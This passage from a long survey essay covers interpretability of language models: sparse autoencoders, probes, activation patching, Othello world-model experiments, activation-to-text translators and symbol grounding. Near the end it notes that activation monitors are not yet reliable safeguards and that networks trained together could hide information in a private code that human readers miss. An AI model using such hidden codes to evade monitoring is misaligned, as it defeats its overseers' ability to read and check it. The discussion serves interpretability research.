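| a term in the weighted sum above | Yes | Yes | Not implied | Yes |
| a fundamental unit of the network | Yes | Not implied | Yes | Yes |
| an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary | Approximately | Yes, by design | Not implied | Not implied |

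A researcher who finds a dictionary entry and reports it as a fundamental unit of the network makes two further claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Can the tool find features that are there?

Researchers can check sparse autoencoders on artificial data because they know the right answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them, so the linear representation hypothesis was true of these data. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 entries and set to use about 20 at a time.

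When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data but found almost none of the directions; one found only 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9 percent. The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as concepts are in real text. All four now accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, but TopK found only 43 percent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

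So a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that aren't the true ones. TopK's success in the easier case shows that this doesn't always happen. But nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model, so researchers can't check in the same way which design has found them.

### Training the tool twice

If the entries belong to the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random numbers they started from. They counted an entry as shared if its counterpart in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, meaning that the two directions were within about 46 degrees of each other. (This is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in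 a space of many dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.)

In the language model Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 entries, the two runs shared only 30 percent of their entries. In the much smaller Pythia 160M they shared 42 percent, and after nine runs about 35 percent of the entries in a typical dictionary still appeared in no other dictionary. Some entries without a counterpart had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

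In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of the 16,384 entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The unstable entries were active less often, and their labels were more likely to mention fragments of words (39 percent, compared with 11 percent for stable entries). Deleting unstable entries also did less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next word than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable entries.

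The unstable entries of different runs nevertheless lay in much the same region of activation space. Two surveyors could lay out grids at different angles on the same field and still agree about where every tree stood. To test whether something similar could happen in an autoencoder, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 80 directions spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the entries for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

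This is a plausible explanation of many unstable entries, although Gerasimov and colleagues caution that it may not explain all of them. It also makes disagreement between runs weaker evidence that there are no true features. The plane contained 20 true directions, and the autoencoders found the plane but did not consistently recover the directions within it.

The amount of disagreement also depends on the tool. An older design that penalises the size of z had almost no unstable entries on the same layer of GPT-2, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately, accounting for 83 percent of the variation compared with 89 percent for TopK.

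### Features that split

Larger dictionaries often have several specific entries where a smaller one has one general entry. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have no principled way to decide which dictionary is right. Splitting can also leave gaps in the general entry. Paulo and Belrose mention an example in which an entry for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate entry for that word. Other researchers have broken entries down into still more specific ones by training another autoencoder on them.

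One could reply that the general and specific entries are both real, just as there are both animals and lions. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that features are atomic. The number of features in a network would also depend on the level of detail. This matters because some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie.

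### Features of a network that has learned nothing

Most language models today are transformers, networks that compare the words of a text with one another. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the resulting dictionaries rebuilt the activations about as accurately as dictionaries for trained models did, and automatic labels fitted their entries about as well.

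A random network's activations still depend on the words it receives, so an entry can respond reliably to commas. Such an entry is a feature in the sense that it correlates with a property of the text, but the network did not learn it through training. The good scores therefore cannot establish that an entry reflects something the model has learned.

Repeating the runs is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, almost no entries were stable across runs, though the automatic labels could still score highly. Agreement between runs therefore depends on something the network gains from training, which is good evidence that the stable entries aren't just products of the autoencoder.

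Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In autoencoders for real language models, they either fixed the dictionary's directions at their random starting values or let each direction move by at most about 37 degrees. These restricted dictionaries did nearly as well as ordinary ones on how well their labels fitted (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single entries picked out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did as well as ordinary ones at editing the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

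The result for the directions that could move is weaker than it looks, because those directions may still have learned a good deal. A direction that starts at right angles to a concept's true direction and turns 37 degrees towards it ends up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the true direction. But dictionaries with completely fixed directions were also competitive, so these tests are evidently too easy to show that an autoencoder has found the network's own directions.

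### Days arranged in a circle

A single direction suits a concept that can be more or less present. It suits the days of the week less well, because every day has two neighbours and the days at the ends of a line would have only one. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in a circle, and the months too. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. If neighbouring days are a seventh of a turn apart, rotating Monday's position by two sevenths of a turn gives Wednesday.

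A point on a circle is still a weighted sum of two directions, (cos θ)f₁ + (sin θ)f₂, so the finding is compatible with linear addition. But it contradicts the assumption that each direction stands for a concept. The concept here is the position in the plane that f₁ and f₂ span, and neither direction means anything in particular.

Engels and colleagues also thought that the circles reflected continuous time, since phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day's position slightly towards the day before. If so, a point between Monday and Tuesday might stand for Monday night. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) on three language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. At an early layer, they drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation along it in equal steps. Activations in later layers hardly changed while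 the moved activation was near a day's average, but changed quickly between days, as though the model were switching from one day to the next.

They then looked for something that the points between the days might represent. Adding clock times to a sentence moved the day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute at most, while an equally large push away from the circle changed it by one to two hours. Expressing uncertainty, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not place activations between the two days either. The activations stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle.

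Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They note that weekdays are discrete, so a concept such as colour might give a different result. They are also unsure whether low sensitivity to a push reliably identifies naturally occurring activations. But they also looked at more than 30,000 excerpts from web pages, and after they removed the effect of the preceding text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. The circular order is a structural correspondence with the week, but the researchers supplied the curve joining the days.

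### Who chased whom?

Simple addition also loses word order. The vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" have the same sum in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same activation vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks solve it by combining each word, or filler, with a role such as subject or object before adding the results.

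McCoy and colleagues combine the vectors using the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Then cats as subject is (1, 0, 0, 0) and dogs as object is (0, 0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). If dogs are the subject and cats the object, the sum is (0, 1, 1, 0). The numbers in a real network would not be this simple, so they also allow the whole result to be stretched, rotated and shifted.

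To test the proposal, they fitted an equation of this form to a network's activation vectors, replaced the vectors with the values the equation gave, and ran the rest of the network. Its output changed little or not at all. They found such structure in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven large language models, one of which they studied closely on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They could also edit the structure. When they changed the role of "clever" in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

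A defender of the simpler hypothesis could say that the network has one direction for cats as subject and another for cats as object. McCoy and colleagues answer that this would require a separate direction for every combination of word and position, and their equation provides evidence against that. They fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This would be surprising if each combination had its own unrelated direction.

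On this account, the activations divide into parts, but the most basic parts are fillers and roles, which are multiplied together before the products are added. In the example, the vectors for cats as subject and cats as object are at right angles to each other. An autoencoder that stores one direction per entry would tend to give them separate entries and fail to capture what they share. However, researchers have to propose the roles before they can fit the equation, and even if the fit is close, another set of roles might fit equally well.

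### Several vehicles or a simple format?

All these accounts locate features in activation vectors. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory sees no reason to expect a single kind of vehicle for content. Directions may carry content, but so may the distances between the activation vectors for different words, and what the fixed weights store may differ from what the activations carry. The format can also vary, since the number a language model assigns to a piece of a word is arbitrary, while other parts of the model may work more like a thermometer or a map.

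Mallory adds that a relation between two vehicles represents something only if some operation in the system responds to that relation. This condition is much like the one about use that separates a map from a detector. Transformers have an operation that responds to such relations, because their attention heads calculate how closely one word's vector matches another's. Recurrent networks, an older type of language model, compress the text into one vector as they read and have no step that compares words in this way. Two networks could thus contain vectors with the same arrangement, but it would represent something in only one of them, and a list of directions would leave this difference out.

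Colin Klein accepts that language models represent complicated things but argues that the format is, in the words of Sprevak and Fallon, "remarkably simple compared to our own". A format, in his sense, is a way of organising items whatever they stand for. A set has no order, a list has an order and a tree has branches. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, a draft he has put aside while standing by its general argument, reasons as follows:

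1. Human language needs a format with more structure than a list, such as a tree that groups words into phrases.
2. A transformer keeps one vector for each word, and its basic operations ignore the order of these vectors. If the vectors go in shuffled, the results come out shuffled in the same way, so the model has to receive each word's position as part of its vector.
3. In models that generate text, each vector can draw only on the words before it. This gives the vectors an order, but it also prevents later words from changing earlier vectors.
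4. Building a tree seems to require such changes. "Fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" and a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", and only the later words reveal which.
5. So the vectors probably have, at most, the format of a list.

Klein admits that the argument has a gap, because the vector for the last word could contain the whole tree up to that point even though the vector for "fish" stays the same. He sees no obvious mechanism by which a transformer could do this. The experiments by McCoy and colleagues make such a mechanism more likely, since "adjective belonging to the object" is a place in a tree, and the network's behaviour changed as it should when they moved a word there. Klein could reply that a vector may carry information about a tree without being organised as one, just as a photograph of a railway network shows connections but has none that a program can follow.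 But he identifies a format by the operations that respect it, and later steps in the network did respect the edited roles.

### Discovered or constructed?

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts, which they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists choose whether to study ecosystems, organisms, organs or cells according to what they want to explain, without asking which level is the real one. Likewise, one dictionary may be better for controlling a model's output and another for detecting deception. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for someone who expected a unique decomposition. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar conclusion from their experiments, and call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space.

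This is convincing about the level of detail, but a researcher's purpose doesn't decide everything. It could not make the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday stand for Monday night in the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, or make the same entries reappear in run after run on a random network. There are no contour lines on a hillside, and a cartographer chooses to draw one for every ten metres of height, but can still draw them in the wrong place. Similarly, researchers choose the size of the dictionary, the penalty and the words in the label, but the network may not behave as those choices lead them to expect.

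A reader of Williams's post thought the ambiguity between vehicle and content was easier to keep track of than another ambiguity in "feature". Some researchers identify features by statistical patterns in one part of a network, and others by their effect on the whole computation. Standard sparse autoencoder training takes the first approach, because it rewards only describing the activations accurately with few dictionary entries. An entry can therefore be stable, easy to label and present in every run even if no later layer responds to it.

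## What evidence shows that a network represents something?

To find out whether later layers respond to a pattern of activation, and respond to it as a sign of something, researchers have to experiment on the network as a whole. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, works out what such experiments should test. On her account, a network's activations represent a property of its inputs if they meet three criteria:

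1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property.

In her example, a language model that judges whether sentences are grammatical wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher tests for information by training a probe to tell nouns from verbs using only the model's activations. She tests for use by changing the activations so that they distinguish nouns from verbs less clearly, then checking whether the model's judgements get worse. She tests for misrepresentation by changing the activations for "waltzes" so that they indicate a noun, then checking whether the model now accepts the sentence.

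Harding doesn't offer the criteria as a complete definition, because philosophers such as Shea would add other conditions. She also lets the researcher choose the task, and therefore what counts as success or failure for the network.

### Reading a property off the activations

Training a probe for nouns and verbs takes four steps:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled each word, and run them through the network.
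2. Save the activation vector for each word at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier on some of the vectors and their labels. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each label and turns the sums into probabilities.
4. Measure how well the probe labels words from sentences that it hasn't seen.

If the probe predicts well, the activations must carry the information. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, so a word's label has an entropy of one bit, and the probe's average loss on new words is 0.2 bits. The activations then carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label, because no probe could achieve that loss with less.

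If a probe can decode a property from a network's activations, that is only weak evidence that the network represents the property. A large enough probe could learn to recognise dogs from a photograph's pixels alone, so a probe that succeeds on activations may have computed the property itself. A probe can also memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, or rely on a correlated property. For example, a probe for grammatical subjects might only detect words near the start of a sentence.

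John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, uses that label wherever the word appears, and trains the same kind of probe on this control task. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97 percent on real labels and 92 percent on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence about what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as more complex ones at labelling parts of speech, but more selective.

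*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method trains a short prompt and uses the language model itself to assign labels. This scored 74 percent on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. Activations usually carry the identity of the word, which is all that the random labels depend on, so they can help with random labels, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks.

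A probe can be highly selective even if it detects a correlated property instead of the one being tested. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the tested property. To rule out a particular correlated property, researchers need a control designed for it.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe detects. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes language models trained on a board game and tested on positions that could never arise in play. Probes of the models' activations separated these from possible positions perfectly at every layer, but the models kept making ordinary legal moves, so the difference had no visible effect on how they played.

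### Erasing a property

Researchers can test whether a network uses information about a property by removing that information and checking whether the network's output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this with iterative null-space projection (INLP). The researcher trains a linear probe to predict the property, deletes the part of each activation vector that the probe reads, and repeats both steps with new probes until no linear probe can recover the property. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the reduced vectors.

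Removing information from a model gives evidence that the model used it only if the output gets worse in a way that reflects the loss of that information. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time. If it gives "is" and "are" equal probability after a researcher removes the distinction between singular and plural, that is evidence that it used the distinction. A switch to "was" would not be, because the verb is still singular and only the tense has changed.

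Harding has two criticisms of INLP. It removes only what a linear probe can read, so the information may survive in a form that later layers can use. It may also remove too much. Suppose a noun's activation vector is (3, −1). A probe for number reads only the first entry, while a probe for grammatical role adds the two entries and classifies the noun as a subject if the total is positive. The total is 2, so the second probe classifies the noun as a subject. Deleting the first entry to erase number leaves (0, −1), which changes the total to −1, so the probe no longer does. If the model then chooses the wrong verb, the researcher can't tell whether the error came from losing the noun's number or its role.

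Harding therefore requires that an intervention leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged. INLP violates this requirement partly because it makes the probe as uncertain as possible, when the test only calls for making it more uncertain. Williams and colleagues cite her criticism as an example of how philosophical theories can improve experimental methods. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that these two newer methods remove a property with less damage to other information than INLP.

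Better tools can't fully meet the requirement, because nobody can list every property a vector might carry. Harding suggests checking the plausible ones and comparing the results with random changes of the same size. If two properties can't be separated, she is willing to call it indeterminate which one the activations represent. A null result is also ambiguous, because later layers may compensate for the loss.

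### Swapping activations

Researchers can also copy activations from one run of the network into another, a method called activation patching. They might run a model on "The men with the children", save the vector for "men" at one layer, and insert it in place of the vector for "man" in the original sentence. If the model now assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", something in that vector affects which verb the model predicts.

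The method works best with pairs of inputs that differ in a single property, and these are hard to find outside simple examples. Harding adds that the method is poorly suited to testing for misrepresentation. To correct the vector for "waltzes", a researcher could copy one from a sentence where the word is clearly a noun, but would have to assume that the model represents the word correctly there. The experiment shows how the model behaves with a vector from another sentence, which may differ from how it would behave with a correct one.

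Patching also needs controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that some states from a model's written-out reasoning helped the model reach the right answer when researchers patched them in, and that probes could predict which states would help. But states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so the probes might only have been detecting position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes did better in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

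### The Othello experiments

The best-known attempt to combine probes with interventions uses the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore determines the state of the board, but working out that state requires tracking every change of colour.

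In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Each of the 60 playable squares was an arbitrary symbol to the model, which had no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check whether it was repeating games it had seen, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. This model's error rate was 0.02 percent on games with the missing opening.

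They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong about only 1.7 percent at the best layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board. Results from the untrained network partly answer this worry. Its activations also preserve some information about the moves, but nonlinear probes on them were wrong about 26 percent of squares.

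In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) gave a better answer by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. A linear probe then got up to 99.6 percent of squares right, compared with 75 percent for black and white. The information was already in a simple format, but researchers had been testing for colour instead of ownership. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so its colour depends on ownership and turn together, in the way that XOR depends on its two inputs, and no single weighted sum can compute XOR.

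To test whether the model used this information, both groups edited the board inside the network. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state for one square. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit:

x′ = x + αd

Here x is the activation vector, d is the probe's direction for a feature such as "this square is mine", and α sets the size of the change. They made this change at every layer. If the model uses the board information in its activations, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.

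If a position had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the model's top eight predictions. They counted each illegal move on that list as an error and each legal move missing from it as another, so one wrong prediction counted as two errors.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
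| Change a disc's owner, adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

An average of 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The unreachable boards are the strongest evidence, since the model can't have seen any game that led to them.

The case easily meets Harding's criterion of information and also does well on use. The experimenters replaced the information rather than erasing it, and the output changed as expected. Because they checked the complete set of legal moves, they would have noticed if an edit had scrambled much of the rest of the board, but they could not have noticed damage that did not affect which moves were legal.

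The evidence for misrepresentation is less direct. The experimenters gave the model a false board, and it played as though that board were real. This shows that the state can be wrong about the actual game and still guide the model's moves. Harding's test is instead to find a position where the model makes a mistake, correct the board in its activations and see whether the mistake disappears. A model that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would suit this test, since 5 percent of its top predictions were illegal moves.

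The network also makes errors of its own partway through its computation. One unit in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's whenever A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule gives the wrong result when one of those discs belongs to the other player, and later layers usually correct it. That correction makes it reasonable to call the early state wrong about the square, though someone who prefers the term "causal mediator" could call it an unfinished calculation.

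### Does the model have the whole board?

Several groups have since extended these results. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello, recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy, and found that the models had learned similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that one probe reached 99.4 percent accuracy, but a new probe trained after erasing the directions the first had used reached only 33 percent, which is chance among three options. The layer therefore held no second linear copy of the board, though, as with INLP, a nonlinear copy could remain. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that the directions for different squares are related, with square and owner as separate components,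 much like the fillers and roles that McCoy and colleagues found in language models.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each model on two games. One pairing included a variant of Othello in which players remove trapped discs instead of turning them over, so the same moves can lead to a different board. The model's directions for the two games were only moderately similar (cosine similarity of about 0.67), but adding a direction from one game edited the board of the other almost as well as the other game's own direction did. In another experiment, the games had the same rules but used different symbols for the squares. Their directions looked unrelated (0.03) until the researchers rotated one whole set, after which the two sets matched almost exactly (0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions). The model's states for the two games therefore correspond in structure,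 even though the individual directions don't resemble their counterparts.

Other results suggest that the model doesn't depend on its internal board as consistently as a person would. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the model often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so simpler rules may suffice. Yet editing the internal board still changed the model's moves at this stage, giving 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The model therefore seems to have more than one way to find the legal moves.

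In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested behaviour instead of activations. They gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained Othello models on a few labelled games. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, and so did an identical transformer without the earlier Othello training. Models trained to output the board itself often got it wrong but produced one with the same legal moves as the real board.

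Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models are inclined to group boards by their legal moves. This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, which examine how a finished network computes its next move rather than what it learns most readily when trained further. But it does matter for what the network's states represent. The editing experiments measured only legal moves, so they can't distinguish a state that means "this square is mine" from one that means "this square counts as mine for the next move". The probes support the first reading, because they also recover squares that don't affect the next move, but they can't show that the network uses this information. Williams and colleagues criticise the habit of treating behavioural tests as inferior to looking inside a network, and this case supports their criticism.

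The training data matter too. Keyon Vafa and others found that a model trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even when both led to the same board, as described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026). Cao, Hindupur and Ba used the model trained on random games and found that linear probes can tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. They leave the question of whether the model uses this information to future work.

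### Tracing paths through a language model

Othello has known rules, so researchers could decide in advance what to look for, which they usually can't do with ordinary language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a way to look for whole chains of features. The team built a substitute for parts of the model out of features like those in an autoencoder's dictionary, then traced which features increased or reduced the activity of others for a given prompt.

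"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". Because the trace describes a substitute model built to approximate the original, the researchers also tested it on the original. When they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the Texas features, and it is hard to explain if the model simply associates Dallas with Austin. However, the paper also reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

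In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was changing direction. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic now monitors its models in production with systems based on tools that do this. The team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

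### When is a translation correct?

Such a translator is usually a second language model. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The translators could recover facts and tendencies that the other model had acquired in later training, even when the prompt didn't mention them.

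A language model that translates activations into text has the same weakness as a powerful probe, but worse. A linear probe can hold little information of its own, whereas a language model already contains a great deal and may guess the rest. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that systems with no access to the activations could do well on the usual benchmarks, and that the descriptions often reflected information in the translator instead of information in the model being described. The obvious control is to give a second translator only the prompt and conclude that the activations contributed nothing if its descriptions are just as good.

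Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in research that asks models about their own states. Early studies measured only whether a model's reports were accurate, but a model could give accurate reports by applying general knowledge about language models to itself. Later researchers therefore tested whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs could. In 2025, Lindsey added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald replied that Lindsey's results established only that the model noticed a change, not that it knew what the change was about. Similarly, a translator could react to every edit and still describe the edits wrongly.

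Another possible check is to have a separate network rebuild the activation vector from the text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text has preserved most of the information. But networks trained together might develop a private code, using odd word choices to carry information that a human reader would miss. The vector could then be rebuilt accurately from text that doesn't describe it correctly.

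Harding's criteria suggest further tests for translations of a model's activations. Suppose a translation describes the model as treating "waltzes" as a verb, when the word is a noun in the sentence. If the translation correctly describes the model's mistake, changing the activations so that the translation reads "noun" should also make the model accept the sentence, while leaving the rest of the translation roughly the same. A benchmark that scores translations against the facts about the sentence would count the original translation as an error, and would give a higher score to a translator that always output "noun".

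## Do language models represent the world or only text?

Harding's tests can show that a language model uses a state as a sign of something, but they cannot always show what. Suppose one pattern of activation occurs whenever a text is about dogs, and the model relies on it to predict words such as "bark" and "leash". The pattern might be about dogs, or about the word "dog" and the words that tend to appear near it. It might also be about nothing, and only help to turn one list of numbers into another. A model that learns only from text has no contact with dogs. Its input consists of tokens, the words and pieces of words into which software cuts a text, and in the first stage of training its only task is to predict the next token.

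Earlier computer programs raised a similar problem. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a program's symbols could mean anything except to the people who read them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every entry leads only to more entries. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, and the vectors aren't arbitrary, because words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. But as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), these similarities don't yet connect the vectors to anything outside language. They ask how a vector could refer to something in the world without depending on anyone's interpretation.

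In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It has never connected the signal "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller expected it to fail at unusual questions, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they suppose that the octopus is never detected. Even then, its messages could mean nothing except to the people who read them.

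### Five kinds of grounding

People who say that AI lacks "grounding" can mean several things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a state for "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Other inner states, such as an image of a dog |
| Relational | States for other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
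| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation with another or assume that something already has meaning. Harnad favoured sensorimotor grounding, but if the state for "dog" gets its meaning from an inner image of a dog, we still have to explain why the image is about dogs. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

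### Can training supply reference?

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions for reference from teleosemantics, which explains a state's content by its function. A state must have suitable causal and informational relations to the thing it refers to, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models meet the first condition indirectly. The people who wrote the training texts had seen dogs, and their writing reflects this. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

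In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), an exchange on Harnad's blog, an anonymous correspondent similarly compares language models to blind people who learn about the visual world from sighted people. Harnad answers that indirect grounding through words needs direct grounding somewhere. Blind people have direct grounding because they can touch a dog and hear it bark, whereas a text-only model depends entirely on people's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this is a substantial difference. They could reply that the people who wrote the texts have direct contact with the world, in which case the dispute is about whether direct and indirect grounding have to occur in the same system.

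The second condition is harder to meet, because next-word prediction seems to select states only for carrying information about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a chatbot to give answers that people prefer:

1. One thing people prefer is factual accuracy.
2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world.
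3. So this training favours inner states that help to produce accurate answers because they carry information about the world.
4. Such states have the function of carrying that information, and misrepresent when they get it wrong.

The third step is the weak point. Training depends on what the raters believe, or on a second network that imitates their ratings. If the raters all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". The states might therefore have the function of tracking what raters will accept. A defender can answer that developers use raters because raters are usually right, so accuracy helps to explain the selection. This disagreement resembles the dispute over whether a frog's visual state means "food" or "small dark thing", and may not have a more definite answer.

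Jumbly Grindrod objected in a 2024 paper that such a marginal procedure could hardly determine whether models have meaning, when they are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, because simple animals have states with content and a complicated system might have none.

They argue more tentatively that, in some domains, predicting text could be enough by itself for a model to represent the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so keeping track of the situation can be more efficient than memorising descriptions. Their best example is the Othello model, which had an internal record of the board that researchers could change. But unlike the location of someone's dog, which does not follow from any text, the position on an Othello board follows entirely from the rules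 and the list of moves. The model therefore tracks something its input never states, but not something independent of that input.

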